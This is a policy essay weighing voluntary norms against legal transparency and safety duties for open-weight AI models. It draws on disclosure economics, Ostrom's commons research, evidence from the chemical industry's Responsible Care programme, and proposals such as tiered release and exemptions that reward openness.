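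CDT points out that in 2024 nobody had settled what an AI audit should consist of, and researchers doubted whether the available tests measured real risk. A law requiring a particular test could have entrenched a bad one, so CDT wanted the government to invest in better measurement and encourage good practice instead. This is a good argument against detailed statutes, but legislators can also set a goal and leave the methods to a code, as the EU did. Flexibility also lets a company drop a voluntary practice as easily as it took it up.

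Supporters of norms still want AI regulated, but most would apply the law to the use of models and leave their development alone. Howard would generally hold the person who causes harm liable, not the toolmaker. He would also require people to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks beforehand in some cases. CDT points out that American housing and lending laws already apply to landlords and lenders who use AI, and that a model that seems fair on its own can still produce unfair decisions as part of a larger system. AI Frontiers mentions others who can prevent harm, including banks that block payments and companies that control the precursors for weapons.

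Regulating how a model is used works well when the user is a bank or a hospital, which the authorities can find and which has a lot to lose, but badly when the user is an anonymous criminal who has downloaded the model. Even a bank needs information that only the developer has, such as what kinds of data went into the model. Rules about use are therefore a good reason not to address every risk by regulating the model itself, but they are a poor substitute for disclosure by developers.

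AI Frontiers also argues that governments should have confident evidence of serious risk before they restrict open models. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly argues that government restrictions are currently a greater danger than any security risk from open models. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but AISI has since found that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattack tasks. The demand for confident evidence is also a much stronger argument against a ban than against a transparency duty. A government needs less evidence to require a company to summarise its training data, because the company can still release the model.

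Norms also have a constitutional advantage in the US. American courts have treated source code as speech, and CDT expects them to be very sceptical of any law that requires developers to get a licence before publishing weights. Courts might distinguish weights from code, since nobody can read weights. They are more willing to let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, but a rule that also covered hobbyists and non-profits would probably face a stricter test.

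### Templates, definitions and licences

Open communities have developed several tools for putting their norms into practice. The original model card has nine sections, including ones on the model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and ethical concerns. Hugging Face offers a similar template, and the completed card appears on the model's main page. A developer can leave any section blank. Howard also mentions datasheets for datasets, a companion format that describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected.

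The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't always have to publish the data itself.

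The Model Openness Framework, one of several attempts to map degrees of openness that CDT cites, has three classes:

- Class III, the lowest, requires the weights, the architecture, a technical report, test results, a model card and a description of the data.
- Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
- Class I adds the data sets, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

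Developers classify their own releases. A company that publishes the weights and little else doesn't reach even Class III.

Responsible-use licences list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions. BigScience, an international research project, published an early one in May 2022. CDT thinks such terms could support takedowns or legal claims against people who break them, though they may be harder to enforce against anonymous users. Restrictions such as a ban on weapons work also conflict with another community norm, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which requires licences to allow use for any purpose.

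Some developers use gated downloads. On Hugging Face, they can require people to accept terms and share contact details before downloading the weights, and can approve each request themselves. The developer then knows who has the model, at least until one of those people posts a copy elsewhere.

Large companies have contributed guidance too. Meta published a guide to responsible use with Llama 2, and Google published a toolkit with its Gemma models. CDT saw these as signs that norms for open release were forming and urged rich AI companies to invest much more in such work.

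### Why silence might unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies will disclose voluntarily if buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their result as showing that, in equilibrium, sellers reveal everything if they can prove any true claim.

Suppose that the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they think a model is worth. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would pay for average quality, 50. Developers with models above 50 would then gain by disclosing. The remaining models would average 25, so developers with models above 25 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst model has nothing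 to gain by disclosing, and buyers rightly assume the worst of any developer that stays silent.

Now suppose that disclosure costs 10. When buyers pay 50 for a silent model, developers above 60 gain by disclosing. The silent models then average 30, so developers above 40 disclose. The cut-off keeps falling, to 30, then 25, then 22.5, and settles at 20. A developer at exactly 20 keeps 10 after paying to disclose. It would also get 10 by staying silent, because the silent models run from 0 to 20. If *t* is the cut-off and *c* is the cost:

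t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of disclosing | Who discloses | Share of developers | Price of a silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone (the worst is indifferent) | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 50 or more | Nobody | 0% | 50 |

Raising the cost from 10 to 30 therefore halves the share of developers who disclose. Writing the document is only part of that cost. A developer that describes its training data in detail also helps its competitors and may give copyright holders grounds to sue.

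The effect of disclosure costs depends on how valuable the models are. If quality ran from 0 to 200 and disclosure cost 20, 80% of developers would still disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves more generally that scaling up values and costs together leaves the probability of disclosure unchanged. Disclosure should therefore spread as models become more valuable, unless the legal and competitive costs rise just as fast.

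The arithmetic also provides an argument against a mandate, though it is weaker than it looks. Buyers pay 50 on average whether or not anyone discloses, because disclosure only moves money from worse developers to better ones. When disclosure costs 30, 40% of developers disclose voluntarily, so the average cost is 12 per developer. A mandate would raise that to 30. The extra 18 is wasted if people use the information only to set prices, but one of the main reasons for wanting it is to make other decisions, such as keeping a bad model out of a hospital.

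Unravelling also depends on claims that buyers can verify, which excludes most statements about training data and unpublished safety tests. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unravelling fails when buyers don't know how much evidence a seller has and the seller can't prove that it has none. AI developers are often in this position. Outsiders can't tell a company that never tested whether its model could help someone build a weapon from one that ran the test and didn't disclose a bad result.

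Even when disclosure is free, many developers may publish nothing if buyers can't tell who has test results. Suppose that half of all developers have none, and that their models are as good on average as everyone else's. Buyers then can't assume that a silent developer is hiding the worst results. They pay about 41 for a silent developer's model, so developers with results below 41 withhold them. In total, about 71% of developers publish nothing, including the half with no results.

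Unravelling also requires buyers to pay attention. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports that it is often incomplete in practice. Before nutrition labels were compulsory, makers of healthier foods tended to label them, while makers of less healthy foods often didn't. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought, which suggests that shoppers hadn't assumed the worst of unlabelled food. The same paper warns that developers can choose flattering material for a voluntary model card. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds that AI companies may attract more users with flattery and signs of trustworthiness than with evidence that users can check. Many users apparently don't mind silence much, since several of the most influential open developers disclose little.

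Even attentive buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. A business loses money when its model gives wrong answers, so it has a reason to ask for test results. It loses much less if the developer trained the model on pirated novels, or if a stranger uses the same weights to attack a hospital. Reputation should therefore work best for capability and reliability, and worst for copyright and misuse. The EU's open-source exemption makes roughly the same distinction, since it leaves the copyright and systemic-risk duties in place.

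### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

Communities can also enforce rules without relying on buyers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves, in some cases for centuries. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet.

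Every open developer benefits from the willingness of governments and the public to tolerate open release, and one reckless release could end that tolerance for all of them. This makes tolerance a shared resource that developers can exhaust, like fish or grass, even though copying the weights themselves does not use them up.

| Ostrom's condition | How far open-model communities meet it |
|---|---|
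| Clear limits on who belongs and what they share | Poorly: anyone can download or publish |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Well: developers write templates for their own work |
| Members help to make the rules | Partly: public drafting of some definitions, but companies write their own licences |
| Monitoring by members, or by people who answer to them | Partly: anyone can test weights, but not check private data |
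| Graduated sanctions | Poorly: little between criticism and removal |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly: public discussion threads, but no tribunal |
| Governments respect the right to self-organise | Largely: the EU exempts many open releases from some duties |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Partly: projects, platforms and foundations, loosely connected |

Monitoring in Ostrom's cases was often simple. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a farmer could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter, and anyone could count them. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so he had a good reason to look for them. Open communities have many capable testers, but they earn no share of a fine for checking a model card against the model. People outside an AI company also can't inspect its private data sets to find out, for example,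 how many books they contain.

Open communities do worse on sanctions. Ostrom found that a first offence usually brought a small penalty, which rose for people who kept breaking the rules. A small penalty reminds an otherwise cooperative member that others are watching, and the threat of larger ones assures everyone else that they aren't fools to comply. A hosting platform could similarly put a warning on a model whose model card is blank, and later block the developer's new uploads. This would have less effect on a large company that can distribute its weights from its own website.

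Ostrom's conditions suit small, stable groups, but the community that modifies open models is large. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to AI Frontiers. The companies that release the strongest open-weight models are few enough to watch one another, but they are commercial rivals based in different countries, and they have no common body that could punish any of them.

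### The assumptions behind the case

Self-regulation doesn't have to work perfectly to be the better choice, because a badly designed law could do more harm than weak norms. But the case for relying on norms alone does depend on several claims about how developers and users behave:

- Most developers document their models without a legal duty, and the makers of the most popular models do so at least as well as others.
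- Their documents are accurate and cover unflattering results, and outsiders can find out when they don't.
- Users notice missing information and choose other models because of it. Without this, reputation gives developers little reason to disclose, however cheap disclosure is.
- Disclosure stays cheap compared with what a developer gains from it, even where copyright claims and competition are serious risks.
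- Developers tighten their norms as models become more capable, and keep to them when a rival doesn't.
- Licences, platform rules and laws on use can deter people from misusing weights that are already public.
- A legal duty would produce little useful information that developers weren't already publishing.

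## The case for legal duties

Supporters of legal duties think developers will keep important information private unless the law makes them disclose it. In its 2023 article, Open Future argued that the law should require every developer of a foundation model to disclose how it trained the model, what data it used, and what resources the training consumed. It called mandatory transparency and documentation "the only truly proven mechanisms" for letting researchers, regulators and civil society assess the effects of AI. The article offers little evidence for this strong claim beyond the history of social media.

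In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen AI companies on disclosure and found that the average score had fallen sharply since 2024. They "do not currently expect transparency to improve based on current market forces" on many of the topics where companies reveal least, such as training data and computing, and they think policymakers should consider intervening there.

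Five of the largest companies finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues infer that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. If they are right, concern for reputation leads companies to disclose some information, but far from all of it. Voluntary disclosure can also lapse. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that scores well on the index, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

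### Documentation as protection in court

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that transparency about safety work also benefits careful developers. They start from American negligence law, which requires a company to take reasonable care even if its competitors don't. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver on board. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

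Courts could use voluntary AI standards in a similar way. NIST, the US standards agency, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and its guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risks. A developer that publicly endorses the framework but has no such plan may struggle to show that it took reasonable care. A developer with thorough records can show what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get.

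If this is right, developers already have a reason to document their work without a new law. Kierans and colleagues reply that some companies gain from secrecy in the short term, and that negligence law can't prevent every harm because it applies only after harm has occurred. Records can also hurt a developer, since a claimant can use them to prove that the developer knew about a danger. A careless developer may therefore prefer to keep no records, which is a better argument for a mandate than the benefits of documentation to careful developers.

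The promised protection is also less certain for open-weight developers. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be similarly liable when others misuse their systems. A company that has published its weights can't secure the copies, so even excellent records might not protect it under such a rule.

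### Why developers might stay silent

The argument for mandating transparency begins with the fact that developers know things about their models that users can't find out. Kierans and colleagues give an example from medicine. When a patient is harmed after a doctor relies on AI software, it is hard to tell whether the doctor or the software was at fault. Hospitals also can't judge which uses are appropriate without knowing how the developer built and tested the system. Test results published at release help, but a failure may result from an earlier decision about training.

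Second, people who never chose the model may bear much of the harm. Kierans and colleagues compare advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than the whole industry could pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion releases a model that could cause $100 billion of damage. The company can lose at most $5 billion, so even perfectly enforced liability would give it too little reason to be careful.

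Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Kierans and colleagues note that an openly released model may have dangerous abilities that its developer can't easily recall or patch. Communities usually improve their norms by learning from mistakes, but with open weights the first serious mistake may be permanent. This argument supports duties that apply before release much more strongly than duties to publish something afterwards.

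Finally, a developer that discloses alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Disclosure can produce benefits that developers share, such as public trust in open models. The unravelling model left these out and included only the money that better developers take from worse ones by disclosing.

Suppose there are ten developers. Disclosing costs each of them 10, because competitors copy its methods and copyright holders sue, and each disclosure is worth 2 to every developer, including the one that makes it. A developer that discloses alone loses 8. If all ten disclose, each receives 20 and pays 10, so everyone gains 10. But if the other nine disclose, the last one does better by staying silent, with 18 instead of 10. If *b* is the benefit to each developer, *c* is the cost and *n* is the number of developers, this problem arises whenever:

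b < c < n × b

Suppose each of ten developers loses 10 by disclosing, and each disclosure is worth 2 to every developer. No developer gains by disclosing alone, but a law that binds all ten leaves each better off by 10. If the law binds only five and the rest stay silent, the five that disclose break even, while the others gain 10 each. If each disclosure were worth only 0.5 to each developer, universal disclosure would leave all ten worse off, and a mandate would have to be justified by its benefits to the public.

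### What disclosure can do without safety duties

Under a transparency duty, a novelist can learn that a developer used her books, or a hospital can learn that nobody has tested a model on medical questions. The disclosed information can also help an injured person prove negligence, but only if it reaches them. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let claimants see documents about high-risk systems, but the EU abandoned it in 2025.

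Disclosure doesn't make a model safe, however. A company could truthfully report that it hadn't tested whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, publish the weights the same day, and still comply with a pure transparency duty. Only a safety duty could require it to run those tests before release.

The supporters of legal duties want different amounts of each:

| Who | Disclosure | Duties beyond disclosure |
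|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Training methods, data and resource use, for all foundation models | Heavier duties only for models that well-resourced operators deploy at scale |
| Wan and colleagues | Possible intervention on topics where markets don't produce information | Outside the scope of the index |
| Kierans and colleagues | Records of tests, safety decisions and unexpected abilities throughout development | Outside audits, safety boards that can halt work, and certification that limits liability |

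Open Future's position is the least demanding for small open projects. It accepted that independent developers often lack the money and organisation to meet the heavier duties, and it supported exempting basic research and early prototypes from the law. Kierans and colleagues ask for much more, but they focus on systems that could cause catastrophes.

### Responsible Care

The standard test of self-regulation without sanctions comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

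Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify what results to achieve. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually, but it could choose how and by how much, and even a scheme to save office paper counted. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require anyone outside the company to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

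King and Lenox studied about 3,600 plants at about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total expected from a plant of the same size making similar products.

Companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership as a smokescreen, since a common standard makes good and bad companies look alike. But the negative effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company's performance before and after it joined or left. They therefore warn against claiming that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it didn't help. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half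 over the period, so companies could improve without the programme.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies chose whether to join. Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, makes this criticism and proposes a way round it. They look for something that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join the programme, but wouldn't by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

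*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this approach to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline. The early draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and found an increase only in some of its tests. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

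In contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in their study of accidents, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a 69% reduction. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but the estimate corrects for which companies joined.

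This estimate is much shakier than the pollution result. It passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, and it implies that members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at other plants. Another method, which matched members' plants with similar ones elsewhere, also found a reduction in accidents, but of only 0.66.

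Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the programme's different results for accidents and pollution by what companies stood to gain. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and managers can achieve a lot by paying attention. The programme made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often takes expensive equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals, so the company might get nothing back. Self-regulation seems to have worked when companies only needed reminding of their own interests, but not when they had to make sacrifices for other people.

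The association later made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. These results don't prove that certification did nothing, but they weaken the case that an auditor alone can fix a voluntary scheme.

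King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which another scholar had judged highly successful. That body could turn to a government regulator, and twice gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Later, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* described effective programmes as having an outside threat, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. The EU's code of practice is more like the nuclear scheme than early Responsible Care, because signatories still answer to a regulator that can fine them.

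### Are open developers like chemical companies?

Open developers also depend on a shared reputation, but King and Lenox point out a weakness in this kind of shared interest. A fisherman who overfishes damages the stock he lives on, but a polluting company suffers only if the public notices and blames the industry. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. Open developers could similarly defend their reputation by campaigning for openness without improving their documents or tests.

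The chemical association was in some ways better equipped for self-regulation than the open-model community is. It had a membership list, annual reports and regular meetings where chief executives could shame one another, whereas anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face without joining an association. If Responsible Care couldn't make chemical companies reduce pollution, a looser community will probably struggle to make developers disclose their training data.

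But many members of open communities are researchers or hobbyists who gain more from recognition than from secrecy, and outsiders can run the weights to test a developer's claims. The comparison therefore applies much better to the commercial companies behind the strongest open-weight models than to a university laboratory. It also applies better to what developers keep private, such as data and unpublished tests, than to a model's abilities.

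The way researchers discovered the programme's failure also supports mandatory disclosure. Since 1987, US law has required plants to report their toxic emissions, and all the pollution studies relied on those reports. King and Lenox write that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public record, so a voluntary programme for AI developers could fail in the same way and nobody could show it.

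### Disclosure that nobody reads

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines laws that require one party to give another standard information to help them choose. For example, lenders must explain their interest rates and fees, and doctors must describe the alternatives to surgery. The paper reviews research on many such laws and concludes that they regularly fail. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

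They think the method itself leads to failure because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it usefully, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and act on it. People face too many decisions to do this for each one. Even when a disclosure law seems to work, they argue, its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits, and the law can take the place of better regulation.

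The critique applies to some AI documents. A hobbyist choosing among a hundred models probably won't read a forty-page safety report, and a longer report wouldn't help. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider are writing about disclosures meant to help individuals choose, and much of the information about AI models is for specialists. A training-data summary can be useful if a few copyright lawyers read it, and the AI Office employs people who can read technical documentation. Few Americans have studied chemical plants' emissions reports, but a handful of economists used them to test a programme covering a large part of the industry.

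A harder objection to answer is that a legislature could pass a weak transparency law and then consider AI dealt with, displacing better regulation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, advise policymakers to decide which problems need regulation, and then which kind would help. For dangerous open-weight models, that advice could easily lead to safety duties. It doesn't particularly support voluntary model cards, which are as likely to go unread as mandated disclosures.

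### Box-ticking and capture

A company can also follow a rule while ignoring its purpose. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance allowed serious safety problems to persist. The researchers called one of the habits behind this "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI developer could similarly fill in every section of a government template with vague statements, or run only the tests its model will pass.

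To prevent this, Kierans and colleagues would require developers to record why they accepted particular risks, let outside auditors inspect models during development, and give independent safety boards the power to stop work. The certification results from the chemical industry suggest that auditors may not be enough, particularly if they check procedures rather than outcomes. A rule that requires specific facts, such as the names of the largest data sources, is harder to satisfy with vague statements, but it also becomes outdated sooner.

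Another objection is that large companies may use regulation to shut out smaller ones. They can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue, and they can afford to lobby over the details. Howard's warning about power concentrating in a few companies is a version of this objection. Open Future also distrusts large companies, and quotes the European commissioner Thierry Breton as saying that "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest". It uses the remark to argue for binding rules, but companies can also shape a binding law to their advantage.

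Lighter duties for small developers are a more convincing reply. A duty to describe data and tests costs much less than a licence, and gives a regulator fewer chances to favour anyone. The danger is greater with the certification that Kierans and colleagues propose. They model it on a 1957 American law that capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents at the amount of insurance it could get. If AI companies could limit their liability by passing an expensive certification, established companies would get the protection, while small rivals would remain fully liable. Self-regulation can also serve established companies. The chemical association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful government regulation.

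### What a mandate needs in order to work

The case for legal duties depends on what governments and readers can do, as well as on what developers won't do voluntarily:

- Regulators can specify what they want precisely enough that a vague answer breaks the rule, and can update the requirement as the technology changes.
- They can verify what developers report, including facts about private training data that nobody can check from the weights.
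- They can find and penalise developers that don't comply, including foreign ones, so that honest companies don't bear the costs alone.
- Someone with the skill and motive to use the information receives it in time. For an irreversible danger, that means before release.
- The duty produces information that developers would otherwise withhold, and it is worth more than the cost of producing it.
- Developers respond by improving their disclosures or their models. They don't simply stop running tests whose results they would have to publish.
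- For safety duties, tests before release can identify serious dangers well enough to justify delaying or stopping a release.

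## Proposals between the two

A legislature has options between relying on norms and imposing the same duties on everyone. It can make duties heavier for riskier models, excuse developers who publish more, offer companies incentives to release weights, or regulate the sites and foundations that distribute other people's work.

### Release graded by risk

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They don't number their tiers, but their recommendations amount to four levels of access:

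- Anyone can download the weights. This would remain the rule for most models.
- Only vetted researchers can download them. This is for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but would clearly help science. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already screens researchers in this way.
- People can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that never gives them the weights.
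- Nobody outside the company gets access, because no form of release would be safe.

Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and publish the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would test their models against those standards before release, and governments would enforce the standards. No common standard exists yet, so each developer decides for itself. For example, Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so the comparison shows that companies follow different procedures, but not that R1 was dangerous.

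Others would base similar duties on a model's capability. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, Amodei has called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether or not their weights are public. *Cui Bono* adds that this would suit Anthropic commercially. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory review, with models that fail it not released at all.

Grading suits open weights because the heavy duties apply before release, when the developer can still decide against it, and small models are exempt from them. But someone has to set the thresholds, and experts disagree about where the danger lies. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND, a research organisation. Both found that making such a weapon still took substantial human expertise. The National Academies concentrated on specialised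 design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND looked at general language models and was much more alarmed. The US government's voluntary review, which lasts up to 30 days, has a similar problem. A person familiar with a briefing on the review told Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models the review covers.

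The evaluators may also be too small for the job. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers inadequate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. With an understaffed evaluator, the requirement would do little more than delay releases, and a late result would be of little use once a model's weights were public.

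Users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. This seems to me a reason to test the model with its safeguards removed and to base the decision on that result. Some people think it makes testing the safeguards pointless, an objection that Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* discusses. The tier for vetted researchers has the same weakness as gated downloads, since one leaked copy would end the restriction.

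### Exemptions that reward openness

A law can relax its requirements for developers who publish, as the EU AI Act does with its open-source exemption, instead of ordering developers to publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when such an exemption changes what a developer publishes.

In their model, a generalist company has built a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company may fine-tune it for a particular field. The regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything published, with no limits on use). The companies bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist then decides how much to improve it. Greater openness lowers the specialist's costs, but the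 generalist loses income from access fees and receives a smaller gain in reputation in return.

A generalist that stays below the threshold pays a regulatory cost, which Qiu and colleagues call a penalty. For the EU's exemption, this is the cost of the duties that an open developer escapes. The generalist prefers to meet the threshold only if the penalty is larger than:

p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

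Here θ is the threshold, and α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning. These two values also represent the revenue the model can earn. The symbol δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain from a fully open one, and c is the cost of running the model.

Suppose a model can earn €100 million, fine-tuning adds almost nothing, and running costs are negligible. The generalist keeps half the revenue if the model is closed, and would gain a reputational benefit worth €10 million if it were fully open. The threshold is then 0.2.

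| | Stay closed | Open to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from access | €50m | €40m |
| Reputation | €0 | €2m |
| Cost of documenting and releasing | €0 | €20m |
| Total before any penalty | €50m | €22m |

The exemption therefore has to be worth more than €28 million to the generalist, or more than €56 million if the model earns twice as much and everything else scales in proportion. These figures are invented, and they rest on the paper's assumption that the cost of release rises with both performance and openness. Still, being excused from technical documentation is probably worth far less than these amounts to a large company, so the EU's exemption may mostly reward developers who would have published their weights anyway.

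Qiu and colleagues find that the effects of regulation depend on the strength of the original model and on how the openness threshold and penalty are set. When the model is weak, a penalty can leave both companies better off, because the generalist opens a model it would have kept closed and the specialist improves it enough to increase the revenue they share. When the model is strong, a well-chosen threshold still encourages the specialist to improve it but leaves the generalist worse off. If the threshold is too strict relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so both companies lose and openness doesn't increase. Extreme combinations of threshold and penalty drive the generalist out of the market. They conclude that penalties should vary with a model's performance, so that the makers of strong models can't treat them as a business expense.

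In their model, a generalist that opens its model because of the rule does just enough to meet the threshold, so the choice of threshold is very important. The EU's exemption, for instance, doesn't require developers to describe their training data in detail, so it gives them no reason to do so. Singapore's framework, which Qiu and colleagues describe, expects open-source models to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain them. A developer that met that standard would reveal much more, but few commercial developers would try.

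The paper leaves out safety risks and competition between generalists, and it assumes that the regulator can see how open a model is. In practice, an exemption gives companies a financial reason to call a model "open source" when it isn't. Venzke (2024), in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies about such "open-washing". The Abundance Institute (2024) doubts that governments can draw principled lines, because it expects dozens or even hundreds of variations in openness. That seems too pessimistic, since a law can list what a developer must publish, and an official can quickly check whether the weights download and whether the licence bans commercial use. It is much harder to judge whether the accompanying documents are any good.

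### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the leading AI companies want more freedom to cooperate. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked in September 2026 for a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such limits as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections only partly cover them. Just Security reports that even for ordinary security work, the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere.

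In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose protecting companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. Companies that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

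The memo's main aim is to compete with China. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think irregular American releases largely explain this, because developers can't plan around them. They also worry about security. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, while American reference models complied with 8%. That difference matters for companies that use a model unmodified, but much less for an attacker willing to retrain it.

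In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring large companies to publish small models, instead of offering them something in return for releases. The small models would be distilled from the companies' largest ones and trained in a similar way, so that outsiders could use them for safety research. A small model is safer to publish, but it may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous. Reassuring results from it would then be weak evidence that the original is safe.

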